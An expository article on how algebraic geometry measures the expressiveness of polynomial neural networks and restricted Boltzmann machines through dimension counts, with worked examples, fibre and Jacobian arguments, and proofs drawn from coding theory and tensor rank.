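# Algebraic statistics and the expressiveness of neural networks: what dimension counts show

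## How a network's weights map to functions, and what dimension counts

Algebraic statistics is the branch of mathematical statistics that studies statistical models with algebra and geometry. Polynomials parametrise many familiar families of probability distributions, and the probabilities in such a family then satisfy polynomial equations of their own. Consider two independent trials, each with success probability t. The chances of zero, one and two successes are p_0 = (1 − t)^2, p_1 = 2t(1 − t) and p_2 = t^2, and for every t these numbers satisfy

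p_1^2 = 4 p_0 p_2.

Conversely, any three non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and obey this equation come from some value of t. The model is therefore a curve inside the triangle of all distributions on three outcomes. Estimating t means locating a point on the curve, and testing the model means checking whether a distribution lies on it.

Karl Pearson applied polynomial algebra to mixtures of Gaussian distributions long before algebraic statistics had a name. In 1998, Persi Diaconis and Bernd Sturmfels introduced a way to sample from discrete distributions using Gröbner bases, a standard tool for computing with systems of polynomial equations. The term "algebraic statistics" first appeared around 2000, in a monograph by Giovanni Pistone, Eva Riccomagno and Henry Wynn.

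### How the methods reached neural networks

A neural network of the plain, fully connected kind takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable weights, applies a fixed function (the activation) to each entry of the result, and repeats these steps layer after layer. If the activation is a power such as x^2, the output is a polynomial in the inputs, and the coefficients of that polynomial are themselves polynomials in the weights. The weights now stand where t stood, and the coefficients stand where the probabilities stood. A network with two inputs, one hidden neuron that squares, and one output computes

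w(a x_1 + b x_2)^2 = wa^2 x_1^2 + 2wab x_1 x_2 + wb^2 x_2^2.

The three coefficients c_11, c_12 and c_22 satisfy c_12^2 = 4 c_11 c_22, which is the equation of the two-trial model with the variables renamed. This equation confines the coefficients to a surface, so the network has only two degrees of freedom even though it has three weights.

*On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019) proposed the dimension of such a set as a precise measure of what a deep polynomial network can express. Kubjas, Li and Wiesmann (2024) used the three-weight network above as an example in *Geometry of Polynomial Neural Networks*, which they wrote in connection with a research programme on algebraic statistics and published in the journal *Algebraic Statistics*. The field got its present name from *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues,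 2025), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning that proposed "neuroalgebraic geometry" and described it as the machine-learning counterpart of algebraic statistics. The community is still small but growing. IPAM, a mathematics institute at UCLA, has scheduled an *Algebraic Geometry* workshop for February 2027 that is to cover feature learning, compression and verification of networks, among other subjects.

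Engineers rarely use polynomial activations, an objection that Marchetti and colleagues raise themselves. They answer that polynomial networks let researchers state common intuitions about networks exactly and sometimes prove them. They add that polynomials can approximate any continuous activation as closely as one likes on a bounded range, which is a reason to expect similar behaviour with other activations but does not prove it. In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) call the idea that generic polynomial activations represent other activations a "meta-belief" of the field, and they warn that ReLU, the piecewise linear activation max(0, x), might behave differently.

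### The parameter map and the spaces around it

An architecture is a list of layer widths (d_0, d_1, ..., d_L), where d_0 is the number of inputs, d_L the number of outputs, and the numbers in between are the widths of the hidden layers. Layer i has a weight matrix W_i with d_i rows and d_(i−1) columns. Each hidden neuron raises its input to the power r, the activation degree. The network has no biases, the constants that practitioners usually add before the activation; leaving them out makes every term of the output have the same degree. In symbols, the network computes

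f_W(x) = W_L σ(W_(L−1) σ( ... σ(W_1 x) ... )), with σ(z) = z^r in each coordinate.

The parameter map φ sends a choice of weights W = (W_1, ..., W_L) to the function f_W. Its domain is the space of all weight settings, whose dimension is the number of weights:

N = d_1 d_0 + d_2 d_1 + ... + d_L d_(L−1).

The first layer produces linear expressions in the inputs, and each of the L − 1 activations multiplies the degree by r. Every output is thus a homogeneous polynomial of degree r^(L−1) in d_0 variables, which means that all its terms have that degree. The ambient space is the vector space of all d_L-tuples of such polynomials, whether or not the network can produce them. Its dimension is the number of coefficients. There are binom(n + m − 1, m) monomials of degree m in n variables, where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, so the ambient space has dimension

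d_L × binom(d_0 + r^(L−1) − 1, r^(L−1)).

With two inputs, one output and degree 2, there are 3 monomials (x_1^2, x_1 x_2 and x_2^2). With three inputs and degree 4, there are 15 for each output.

The function space M is the set of all functions in the ambient space that the architecture computes exactly for some choice of weights. It is the image of φ, M = {f_W : W any weight setting}. Most papers call it the neuromanifold, although Kubjas and colleagues remark that it is almost never a smooth manifold. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem implies that polynomial equations and inequalities suffice to describe it.

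The inequalities are inconvenient, so algebraic geometers replace M with the neurovariety V, the smallest set that contains M and can be described by polynomial equations alone. For example, the image of the map that sends a number t to t^2 is the half-line of non-negative numbers. Describing the half-line requires an inequality, and the smallest set containing it that equations alone can describe is the whole line. V can be much larger than M, but the two always have the same dimension, just as the half-line and the line both have dimension 1. Researchers can therefore compute with V and draw conclusions about the number of degrees of freedom of M.

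When V is the entire ambient space, the architecture is filling. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Dérand and colleagues, 2025) calls such a network expressive and its neurovariety thick. The function space then has positive volume in the ambient space. A filling architecture can still miss some functions, as the half-line misses the negative numbers, but no nontrivial polynomial equation holds for all the functions it computes.

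Dimension counts concern the functions that a network computes exactly. The better-known universal approximation theorems concern whether networks of unlimited size can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. Polynomial networks with a fixed activation degree cannot do this. *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) presents dimension as a complement to those theorems, since it measures a given network of finite size and can be computed exactly.

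### Dimension, Jacobian rank and fibres

The dimension of V is the number of independent directions in which one can move within V from a typical point. A curve has dimension 1 and a surface has dimension 2. The dimension of V counts degrees of freedom in the function, whereas N counts degrees of freedom in the weights.

One way to find the dimension is to change the weights slightly and see how the function changes. The Jacobian of φ at a weight setting W is the matrix of partial derivatives of every output coefficient with respect to every weight. Each column gives the rate at which the coefficients change as one weight changes. The rank of the Jacobian is the number of linearly independent columns, which is the number of independent directions in which the function changes.

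Kileel and colleagues prove that this rank never exceeds the dimension of V and equals it for almost all weights. A matrix has rank at least k exactly when some k by k block has a non-zero determinant. For a polynomial network, each of these determinants is a polynomial in the weights, and a polynomial that is non-zero at one point is non-zero everywhere except on a set of measure zero. So the largest rank that occurs anywhere occurs almost everywhere, and standard algebraic geometry identifies it with the dimension of V. A property is called generic if it holds for all weights except those that satisfy some non-trivial polynomial equation. If the rank is k at even one weight setting, the dimension is at least k. A low rank at one setting does not show that the dimension is low, because that setting may be one of the exceptions.

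The other way is to look at the weights that make no difference. The fibre of a function f is the set of all weight settings that produce it, φ^(−1)(f) = {W : f_W = f}. A large fibre means that the network spends many of its weights on describing the same function over and over. The fibre-dimension theorem turns this into an equation. For generic weights W,

dim V = N − dim φ^(−1)(f_W),

so the dimension equals the number of weights minus the dimension of a generic fibre. The idea behind it is the rank–nullity rule of linear algebra. At a generic W, the directions in weight space that the Jacobian sends to zero are those that run along the fibre; the remaining directions change the function, and their number is the Jacobian rank.

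### The unavoidable symmetries and the expected dimension

Every network with activation x^r has fibres of positive dimension, whatever its widths, because the weights around any hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. Multiplying all the weights that enter the neuron by a non-zero number λ multiplies its input by λ and its output by λ^r. If all the weights that leave the neuron are then multiplied by λ^(−r), the next layer receives exactly what it received before. Swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the function unchanged.

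Carried out for all neurons at once, these moves replace the weights as follows, where D_i is an invertible diagonal matrix that holds the scaling factors of hidden layer i, P_i is a permutation matrix that reorders its neurons, and the superscript T denotes the transpose:

W_1 → P_1 D_1 W_1,

W_i → P_i D_i W_i D_(i−1)^(−r) P_(i−1)^T for the layers in between,

W_L → W_L D_(L−1)^(−r) P_(L−1)^T.

Kileel and colleagues call this multi-homogeneity. There are finitely many permutations, so they add copies to a fibre without raising its dimension. The rescalings are continuous, with one free number for each hidden neuron, so they contribute d_1 + d_2 + ... + d_(L−1) dimensions. Kohn and colleagues state the same fact in terms of the Jacobian. If Λ is a diagonal matrix, nudging W_(i−1) by ΛW_(i−1) and W_i by −rW_iΛ leaves the function unchanged to first order. This is the rescaling for λ very close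 to 1.

A generic fibre therefore has at least as many dimensions as the network has hidden neurons. The fibre-dimension theorem then gives an upper bound for dim V, and the ambient space gives another, since V lies inside it. The expected dimension is the smaller of the two:

min{ (d_1 d_0 + ... + d_L d_(L−1)) − (d_1 + ... + d_(L−1)), d_L × binom(d_0 + r^(L−1) − 1, r^(L−1)) }.

Many papers write the first entry as d_L plus the sum of d_i(d_(i−1) − 1) over i = 1, ..., L. It does not depend on r, whereas the second entry, the ambient dimension, grows quickly with r and with depth. For the architecture (3,3,3,3) with r = 2, there are 27 weights and 6 hidden neurons, so the first entry is 27 − 6 = 21, while the ambient dimension is 45. With r = 3, the first entry is still 21, but the ambient dimension is 165. The functions that a deep network of moderate width can represent therefore form a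 set of much lower dimension than the ambient space, and the ratio of the two dimensions shrinks as the activation degree rises.

*The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2025) treats two functions as the same if they differ only by a rescaling of each output, so its dimensions and expected dimensions are both d_L lower than those given here. The gap between expected and true dimension is the same in either convention.

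The defect is the expected dimension minus the true dimension, and it is never negative. An architecture with positive defect is called defective, and its fibres are larger than the rescalings and the ambient space together require.

### A complete example: (2,2,3) with squares

The architecture (2,2,3) with r = 2 is small enough to work out by hand, and Kileel and colleagues and Kubjas and colleagues both use it. Let the two hidden neurons receive

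u = a x_1 + b x_2 and v = c x_1 + e x_2,

and let output k, for k = 1, 2, 3, be p_k u^2 + q_k v^2. There are four weights in the first layer and six in the second, ten in all. Two hidden neurons mean two rescalings, which leaves at most 8 degrees of freedom.

On the other side, each output is a quadratic A_k x_1^2 + B_k x_1 x_2 + C_k x_2^2, so the ambient space has 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. Expanding the squares gives, for every k,

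(A_k, B_k, C_k) = p_k (a^2, 2ab, b^2) + q_k (c^2, 2ce, e^2).

Arrange the nine coefficients in a 3 by 3 table with one row for each output. All three rows are combinations of the same two vectors, so the table has rank at most 2 and its determinant vanishes:

A_1(B_2 C_3 − B_3 C_2) − B_1(A_2 C_3 − A_3 C_2) + C_1(A_2 B_3 − A_3 B_2) = 0.

For example, no choice of weights gives the three outputs x_1^2, x_1 x_2 and x_2^2, because their table of coefficients is the identity matrix, which has determinant 1, and the determinant must be zero. This one equation on a nine-dimensional space leaves eight dimensions, which matches the bound from the weights.

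To show that the dimension is exactly 8, we only need one weight setting where the Jacobian has rank 8. Take a = e = 1 and b = c = 0, so that u = x_1 and v = x_2. Nudging p_k changes only the coefficient of x_1^2 in output k, and nudging q_k changes only the coefficient of x_2^2, which gives six independent directions. Nudging b adds a multiple of p_k x_1 x_2 to each output k, and nudging c adds a multiple of q_k x_1 x_2. If the lists (p_1, p_2, p_3) and (q_1, q_2, q_3) are not proportional, these give two more directions, for a total of 8. Nudging a adds no new direction because it has the same effect as a proportional change in p_1, p_2 and p_3, and the same holds for e and the q_k. These two redundancies are the two rescalings. If the two lists are proportional, the same count gives 7, which is why the definition of dimension refers to generic weights.

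The fibre can also be computed directly. For generic weights, the three rows of the table span a plane in three-dimensional space. The vectors (a^2, 2ab, b^2) and (c^2, 2ce, e^2) lie in that plane and on the cone B^2 = 4AC, which has the same equation as the one-neuron network. The plane meets the cone in two lines. Each line determines one hidden neuron up to scaling, and the output weights then follow from linear equations. The function therefore determines the weights up to the two rescalings and a swap of the neurons, so the fibre has dimension 2, which again gives 10 − 2 = 8. Over the real numbers, some planes meet the cone only at the origin, so the real function space is smaller than the neurovariety, though both have dimension 8.

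The architecture (2,2,3) is not filling, because its dimension of 8 is less than 9, but it is not defective either, because the formula predicts 8. The architecture (3,2,1) with r = 2, which has a single output, is defective. It has eight weights and two rescalings, and the quadratics in three variables form a space of dimension 6, so the expected dimension is 6, but the true dimension is 5. The network computes a combination of two squares, which after rescaling is typically u^2 + v^2, u^2 − v^2 or one of these with the sign reversed. Rotating the pair (u, v) leaves u^2 + v^2 unchanged, and a hyperbolic rotation does the same for u^2 − v^2. This third one-parameter family of symmetries increases the dimension of the fibre from two to three. With several outputs, the same rotation would have to preserve several different combinations of u^2 and v^2 at once, and in general it does not. Kubjas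 and colleagues checked all 27 architectures with one hidden layer, widths up to three and r = 2, and found that only (3,2,1) is defective.

The practical meaning of a defect is less clear than its definition. Massarenti and Mella take it as a sign of redundant weights and infer that a slimmer architecture can achieve the same expressivity. For (3,2,1) this holds only in a weak sense. The next narrower network, (3,1,1), has dimension 3 and cannot replace it. The extra symmetry does allow the pair (u, v) to be rotated until one of the six first-layer weights is zero, so one weight is redundant, but not a whole neuron. Their general point that dimension measures capacity more sharply than the raw number of weights still holds in this example.

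### Linear networks

The symmetries are largest when the activation is the identity (r = 1). The network's function is then the matrix product W_L W_(L−1) ... W_1, which has d_L rows and d_0 columns. Kileel and colleagues treat this as the simplest polynomial network.

Let m be the smallest width in a linear network, input and output included. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, so every function the network computes has rank at most m. Any matrix of rank at most m is the product of a matrix with m columns and one with m rows. Every layer has width at least m, so the remaining layers can pass the m intermediate values along unchanged. The function space is therefore the set of d_L by d_0 matrices of rank at most m. Polynomial equations alone define this set, since a matrix has rank at most m when all its minors of size m + 1 are zero, so the function space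 equals the neurovariety.

The dimension follows from the fibres. Marchetti and colleagues work this out for two layers. Take the architecture (d_0, m, d_L), with a hidden layer no wider than the input or the output. It has m d_0 + m d_L weights. Replacing W_1 by TW_1 and W_2 by W_2 T^(−1) leaves the product W_2 W_1 unchanged for every invertible m by m matrix T, and for generic weights these replacements make up the whole fibre. The matrices T have m^2 free entries, so

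dim V = m d_0 + m d_L − m^2 = m(d_0 + d_L − m).

Adding hidden layers to a linear network without changing its smallest width leaves its function space, and therefore its dimension, unchanged. The architecture (10,3,10) has 60 weights and dimension 3 × 17 = 51. Inserting another hidden layer of width 10 gives (10,10,3,10), which has 160 weights but still has dimension 51. If m equals d_0 or d_L, the formula gives d_0 d_L, and the network can represent every d_L × d_0 matrix.

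A non-linear activation removes most of this freedom. For r of 2 or more, applying x^r to each coordinate does not commute with a general invertible matrix T, only with permutations and, once the scaling factors are raised to the power r, with rescalings. The expected dimension accounts for only these symmetries, so it is too high for many linear networks. For example, (4,2,4) with r = 1 has 16 weights, and subtracting the two rescalings gives an expected dimension of 14. But the matrices T form a four-dimensional family, so the true dimension is 12. The defect of 2 comes from the symmetries that the formula leaves out. Most research on the dimension of x^r networks is about whether they have further hidden symmetries, as (3,2,1) does for r = 2.

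Researchers study the dimension in several ways. A proof can establish it for infinitely many architectures at once, usually under conditions on the widths or on r. An exact computer calculation of the Jacobian rank handles one architecture at a time, but it works for some architectures that no theorem covers. For ReLU networks, the rank varies across regions of weight space, so researchers sample many weight settings and report the ranks they find. Researchers who study learning examine whether the dimension predicts how much data a network needs and which functions training tends to find.

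## Proofs for restricted Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine is a neural network that defines a probability distribution rather than a function from inputs to outputs. Its units take the values 0 and 1 at random. The n visible units stand for the data, such as the black and white pixels of a small image, and the k hidden units do not appear in the data. A weight connects every visible unit to every hidden unit, and no weight connects two units of the same kind. In the 2000s, researchers stacked these machines to train deep networks one layer at a time. Cueto, Morton and Sturmfels (2009) note at the start of *Geometry of the Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, their study of the model's algebra, that this use revived interest in the model. Mathematicians have worked out the model's dimension for every n and k.

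### The model and its polynomial form

Write v for a string of n visible values and h for a string of k hidden values. The machine gives v the probability

p(v) = (1/Z) Σ_h exp(h^T W v + b^T v + c^T h),

where the sum runs over all 2^k hidden strings. W is a matrix of weights with k rows and n columns, b and c hold the biases of the visible and hidden units, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each hidden unit contributes its own separate term to the exponent, so the sum factors. With W_i for the i-th row of W,

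p(v) = (1/Z) exp(b^T v) × (1 + exp(W_1 v + c_1)) × ... × (1 + exp(W_k v + c_k)).

This is not a polynomial in the parameters, but it becomes one if the exponentials of the old parameters serve as new ones. Set β_j = exp(b_j), γ_i = exp(c_i) and ω_ij = exp(W_ij). With two visible units and one hidden unit, the four probabilities are then proportional to

p(00): 1 + γ,

p(10): β_1 (1 + γ ω_1),

p(01): β_2 (1 + γ ω_2),

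p(11): β_1 β_2 (1 + γ ω_1 ω_2).

The same is true for every n and k, because the entries of v are 0 or 1 and so each new parameter appears to the power 0 or 1. The new parameters can take any positive values, and the change of variables is smooth in both directions, so it doesn't change the dimension.

There are nk weights, n visible biases and k hidden biases, or nk + n + k parameters in all. The distributions on n binary variables form a simplex of dimension 2^n − 1, since there are 2^n probabilities that sum to 1. The expected dimension is therefore

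min{nk + n + k, 2^n − 1}.

Unlike the formula for networks with activation x^r, this one subtracts nothing for rescalings, because the states of a hidden unit are fixed at 0 and 1. The remaining symmetries form a finite set. One can reorder the hidden units, or swap the roles of 0 and 1 in hidden unit i by adding W_i to b and then changing the signs of W_i and c_i.

Cueto, Morton and Sturmfels conjectured that the machine always has the expected dimension, and they proved it in many cases.

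### Entrywise products of mixtures

Cueto, Morton and Sturmfels start with the machine that has a single hidden unit (k = 1). If the visible units are independent, p(v) is a product of n factors, one for each unit. They show that this machine gives exactly the mixtures of two such product distributions, one for each state of the hidden unit.

When the 2^n probabilities are arranged in an n-way 2 × 2 × ... × 2 table, the product distributions are the tables of rank one, which make up the Segre variety. A mixture of two product distributions lies on the line through two points of that variety. The secant variety is the smallest set that contains all such lines and can be described by polynomial equations. For k = 1 its equations resemble the determinant of the network (2,2,3) in the previous section. With four visible units, for example, the table can be flattened into a 4 by 4 matrix in three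 ways, and every 3 by 3 minor of each matrix must vanish.

The factored formula for p(v) has one factor for each hidden unit, and each factor is, up to scale, a mixture of two product distributions. So a machine with k hidden units produces the distributions obtained by multiplying k distributions from the one-unit machine entry by entry and rescaling the result to sum to 1. This entrywise product is also called the Hadamard product, and the model is the k-th Hadamard power of a secant variety.

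In this description, each of the k factors has 2n + 1 parameters, n for each of its two product distributions and one for the mixing weight. But moving a product distribution from one factor to another leaves the overall product unchanged, so n parameters are redundant for every factor after the first. The total is k(2n + 1) − (k − 1)n = nk + n + k, as before. In 2009 it was an open question whether the multiplication makes any other parameters redundant.

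### Letting the parameters grow

A single point where the Jacobian has high rank is enough to bound the dimension from below. Cueto, Morton and Sturmfels looked for such a point in the limit as the parameters go to infinity, where the Jacobian becomes very simple.

Let s_i(v) be the probability that hidden unit i is in state 1 when the visible string is v. It equals e^u / (1 + e^u) with u = W_i v + c_i. Apart from a term that comes from Z, the derivative of log p(v) is v_j with respect to b_j, s_i(v) with respect to c_i, and s_i(v) v_j with respect to W_ij. The term from Z is the same for every v, and an extra column of ones takes care of it. In the form that Montúfar and Morton (2015), in *Dimension of Marginals of Kronecker Product Models*, use, the Jacobian rank is thus one less than the rank of the matrix that has, for each of the 2^n visible strings v, the row

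( 1, v | s_1(v)·(1, v) | ... | s_k(v)·(1, v) ).

If we multiply all parameters by α and let α grow, s_i(v) tends to 1 when W_i v + c_i is positive and to 0 when it is negative. In the limit, the i-th block of the row for v is (1, v) in the first case and all zeros in the second, so the matrix depends only on which strings v make W_i v + c_i positive for each i.

The visible strings are the vertices of the n-dimensional cube. The hyperplane W_i x + c_i = 0 slices these vertices into a positive side, where hidden unit i's block is switched on, and a negative side, where the block is zero. A minor of the matrix that is non-zero in the limit is also non-zero for large finite α, so the rank of the limit matrix cannot exceed the rank at those values of α. Any k slicings for which the limit matrix has rank R therefore prove that the model has dimension at least R − 1.

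The method belongs to tropical geometry, which replaces log(e^x + e^y) by max(x, y), a good approximation when x and y are far apart. For a restricted Boltzmann machine, this replacement turns log p(v), up to a constant, into b^T v + max(0, W_1 v + c_1) + ... + max(0, W_k v + c_k), which has the form of a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

### Slicing with error-correcting codes

The remaining combinatorial problem is to find k slicings of the cube that give a matrix of high rank. Cueto, Morton and Sturmfels use slicings that each cut off a corner, meaning a vertex together with its n neighbours, the strings that differ from it in one position. Coding theorists call this set a Hamming ball of radius one. A hyperplane can separate its n + 1 vertices from the rest, and their rows (1, v) are linearly independent.

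Suppose the cube contains k + 1 disjoint balls. Let the first k be the positive sides of the k hidden units, one for each unit. The rows of the last ball are non-zero only in the leading block, while the rows of the i-th ball are also non-zero in block i. The matrix is then block triangular and has rank (k + 1)(n + 1), so the dimension is (k + 1)(n + 1) − 1 = nk + n + k, which is the number of parameters.

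Two balls are disjoint exactly when their centres differ in at least three positions. A set of strings in which every two differ in at least three positions is an error-correcting code, so if one bit of a codeword flips in transmission, the receiver can still tell which codeword was sent. Let A(n,3) be the largest number of codewords in such a code. The machine's dimension equals its number of parameters whenever k + 1 ≤ A(n,3).

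For large k, the proof uses coverings of the cube. Let K(n,1) be the smallest number of balls of radius 1 that cover all the vertices. If k ≥ K(n,1), we can cover the vertices with k balls and trim away the overlaps. This gives slicings for which all 2^n rows are independent, so the model has the full dimension 2^n − 1.

Nobody knows the exact values of A(n,3) and K(n,1) in general, but simple bounds on them give explicit conditions. The machine has dimension nk + n + k if k < 2^(n − ⌈log2(n+1)⌉) and dimension 2^n − 1 if k ≥ 2^(n − ⌊log2(n+1)⌋). When n + 1 is a power of 2, the two thresholds coincide and the conditions give the dimension for every k, because the balls around the codewords of a perfect Hamming code then cover each vertex of the cube exactly once. For n = 3, the balls around 000 and 111 contain four vertices each and together cover all eight, so one hidden unit already gives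 rank 8 and dimension 7.

For other n there is a gap between the thresholds. With 19 visible units, the simple thresholds are 16,384 and 32,768 hidden units. The best codes and coverings that Cueto, Morton and Sturmfels list narrow the gap to between 20,480 and 31,744, where the method gives no answer. The gap mattered more for theory than for practice, since most machines that engineers trained had fewer hidden units than the lower threshold.

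### The general theorem

Montúfar and Morton closed the gap with a 2017 paper in the *SIAM Journal on Applied Algebra and Geometry*, which proves that the binary restricted Boltzmann machine has dimension min{nk + n + k, 2^n − 1} for all n and k.

These proofs still send parameters towards infinity, but only the hidden biases. If every hidden bias c_i is very negative, each hidden unit is almost always off, and two are on together even more rarely. That leaves k + 1 main cases, with either all hidden units off or exactly one on, and each case has its own product distribution over the visible units. To a first approximation, the machine behaves like a mixture of k + 1 product distributions. Such a mixture has (k + 1)n + k = nk + n + k parameters, the same number as the machine.

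The proof makes this precise at the level of the Jacobian. For very negative u, the function e^u / (1 + e^u) is almost equal to e^u. Lowering all hidden biases by a large amount γ therefore makes s_i(v) close to e^(−γ) exp(W_i v + c_i). Multiplying the i-th block of the matrix by e^γ removes the small factor without changing the rank. As γ grows, the matrix approaches the corresponding matrix for the mixture, up to a rescaling of its rows, so the machine's dimension is at least that of the mixture. The comparison concerns only the ranks, and in general the machine cannot produce every distribution that the mixture can.

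The dimension of the mixtures was already known from algebraic geometry. In 2011, Catalisano, Geramita and Gimigliano completed the proof that mixtures of binary product distributions have the expected dimension, except that mixtures of three product distributions on four variables have dimension 13 instead of 14. Together with the comparison, this determines the dimension of every machine except the one with n = 4 and k = 2, which needs a separate argument.

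For a machine with 5 visible units, the theorem shows that 5 hidden units are enough to fill the 31-dimensional simplex. That machine has 35 parameters, and no smaller one could fill the simplex. According to Montúfar and Morton, the smallest machine that earlier work had shown to fill it had 7 hidden units and 47 parameters. They left open a stronger conjecture from 2009, that the piecewise linear model also always has the expected dimension.

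When nk + n + k is at most 2^n − 1, the theorem also implies that generic fibres are finite, so a typical distribution in the model determines the parameters up to finitely many choices. These choices include the reorderings and flips described above, but the dimension alone cannot show whether there are others.

### Four visible units and two hidden units

The exceptional machine has 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 parameters, and its distributions lie in a 15-dimensional simplex. The code conditions do not cover it either, because three balls of radius one in the four-dimensional cube cannot be disjoint, and they contain at most 15 of its 16 vertices.

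If the dimension is 14, a single polynomial equation in the 16 probabilities defines the smallest algebraic set containing the model. Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant posed finding this equation as a problem in their lecture notes on algebraic statistics. Cueto, Tobis and Yu (2010), in *An Implicitization Challenge for Binary Factor Analysis*, confirmed that there is exactly one such equation and found that it has degree 110.

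They found the degree without writing down the equation. They used the variety's description as a Hadamard square to compute its tropical version, a union of 6,865,824 cones. These cones determine the Newton polytope of the unknown polynomial, which is the convex hull of the exponents of its monomials. They found corners of the polytope by picking a random direction and tracking the cones that meet certain rays. Each corner lists the exponents of a monomial that occurs in the equation, and the exponents in one such list add up to the degree, 110.

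Finding all 17,214,912 corners took many more months. The equation has at least one term for each corner and at most about 5.5 trillion terms, the number of monomials with the right degrees. Cueto, Tobis and Yu concluded that solving for the coefficients was not feasible in practice.

Their computation also gives some information about the fibres. A generic distribution in this model splits into its two factors in only one way, up to swapping the factors and moving a product distribution from one to the other.

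For comparison, the determinant that describes the network (2,2,3) has degree 3 and six terms. Both models are one dimension smaller than the space around them. A dimension count therefore predicts one equation for each, but not whether that equation has a few terms or millions.

### Full dimension and universal approximation

Like a filling architecture, a machine of full dimension 2^n − 1 can still miss a large part of the space of distributions. The machine with three visible units and one hidden unit has 7 parameters and the full dimension of 7. But each of its distributions is a mixture of two product distributions, so the covariance of visible units i and j is λ(1 − λ)(δ_i − ε_i)(δ_j − ε_j), where λ is the mixing weight and δ_i and ε_i are the probabilities that unit i is 0 in the two distributions. In the product of the covariances of the pairs 12, 13 and 23, every difference appears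 squared, so the product is never negative. The uniform distribution on 001, 010 and 100 has three negative covariances, so the machine can neither produce it nor come close to it.

A second hidden unit does not remove the problem. Montúfar (2018), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, points out that the machine with n = 3 and k = 2 cannot put most of the probability on the strings with an even number of ones, 000, 011, 101 and 110. The two hidden units have four joint states, and each gives a product distribution with its own vector of biases: b, b + W_1, b + W_2 and b + W_1 + W_2. A product distribution that avoids the odd strings has to concentrate on a single even string, so each joint state would have to take a different one of the four. The four vectors form a parallelogram, so the two pairs of opposite corners have the same sum. But however the four even strings are paired, there is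 a position where one pair has only zeros and the other only ones, so the sum at that position would have to be negative for one pair and positive for the other.

Cueto, Tobis and Yu call this same model a dense subset of the simplex. This is correct in the sense of algebraic geometry, where a set is dense if the only polynomial equation that holds on all of it is that the probabilities sum to 1. A model is a universal approximator if it is dense in the ordinary sense, meaning that every distribution has distributions from the model arbitrarily close to it. Every universal approximator has full dimension, but a model with full dimension may not be a universal approximator.

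The number of hidden units known to be enough for universal approximation is much larger than the number needed for full dimension. Le Roux and Bengio showed in 2008 that r + 1 hidden units can approximate any distribution concentrated on r visible strings, so 2^n + 1 are always enough. Montúfar and Nihat Ay lowered this to 2^(n−1) − 1 in 2011. They paired the vertices of the cube along parallel edges. The visible biases alone can concentrate the distribution on one edge, split in any proportion between its two ends. Each hidden unit then multiplies the probabilities at the ends of another edge by two freely chosen factors greater than 1, leaving the rest almost unchanged.

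For three visible units this gives three hidden units, and the even strings show that two are not enough, so three is the minimum for universal approximation. The model already has full dimension with one. With ten visible units, the model has full dimension from 93 hidden units on, and 511 are enough for universal approximation, so the minimum for universal approximation lies between these numbers. The theorem on dimension gives only the lower end of that range, and it does not bound the distance from the model to a distribution it cannot approximate.

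### Hadamard ranks

*Hadamard Ranks of Algebraic Varieties* (Antolini, Montúfar and Oneto, 2025) extends this theory beyond binary machines. It defines the Hadamard rank of a table of numbers with respect to a variety as the smallest number of points of the variety whose entrywise product is the table. For the secant variety of the binary Segre variety, this rank is the algebraic counterpart of the number of hidden units.

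Their main theorem on dimension generalises Montúfar and Morton's comparison. It shows that an entrywise product of mixtures has at least the dimension of a single larger mixture. One consequence is that a model with binary visible units has the expected dimension for any choice of hidden units, including those with more than two states. The only exception is the model with four visible units and a single three-state hidden unit, which is the defective mixture of dimension 13.

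Antolini and colleagues also prove that the entrywise powers of an irreducible variety eventually fill the space unless one of the coordinates is zero on the whole variety or the variety satisfies an equation with only two terms. Tables for two independent variables, for example, satisfy p_00 p_11 = p_01 p_10. If two tables satisfy this equation, so does their entrywise product. Multiplying product distributions therefore gives only product distributions.

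They show that any individual table x with no zero entries has Hadamard rank at most twice the generic value. For a generic table y, x is the entrywise product of xy and 1/y, which are both generic, so each needs only the generic number of factors. With ten binary variables the generic number is 93, so 186 factors are enough for every table without zeros.

That is far below 511, but it is not a bound on hidden units, because the factors may have negative or complex entries and a Boltzmann machine multiplies only factors with positive entries. For three binary variables, for example, the secant variety is the whole space and a single factor is always enough, yet a machine needs three hidden units to approximate every distribution. Antolini and colleagues list among their open problems how many positive factors are needed to come arbitrarily close to any given table.

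## Proofs for polynomial networks with one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer and one output computes a weighted sum of powers,

f(x) = w_1 ℓ_1(x)^r + ... + w_(d_1) ℓ_(d_1)(x)^r.

Here ℓ_i(x) = a_i · x is the linear form that hidden neuron i receives, a_i is the list of its d_0 incoming weights, and w_i is its outgoing weight. The architecture (d_0, d_1, 1) therefore computes the linear combinations of at most d_1 rth powers of linear forms. Algebraists have studied such sums since the 1850s. In 1995, James Alexander and André Hirschowitz completed the dimension count for every d_0, d_1 and r.

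### Tensor rank and secant varieties

A tensor of order r is an array of numbers with r indices, so a matrix is a tensor of order 2. A tensor is symmetric if reordering the indices of an entry never changes the entry's value. Every homogeneous polynomial of degree r in d_0 variables corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor of order r whose indices run from 1 to d_0. Dividing each monomial's coefficient equally among the entries whose indices spell out that monomial gives this tensor. Kubjas and colleagues give the example x_1^3 + 3x_1 x_2^2 + 3x_2^3, whose tensor has T_111 = 1, T_122 = T_212 = T_221 = 1, T_222 = 3 and zeros elsewhere.

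The power (a · x)^r corresponds to the tensor whose entry at position (j_1, ..., j_r) is the product of a_(j_1), ..., a_(j_r). Such a tensor, or any non-zero multiple of it, has rank one. The symmetric rank of a tensor is the smallest number of these rank-one terms that add up to it. For r = 2, it is the ordinary rank of a symmetric matrix. Because the weights are real, the terms must have real entries, and the function space of (d_0, d_1, 1) is the set of symmetric tensors of symmetric rank at most d_1.

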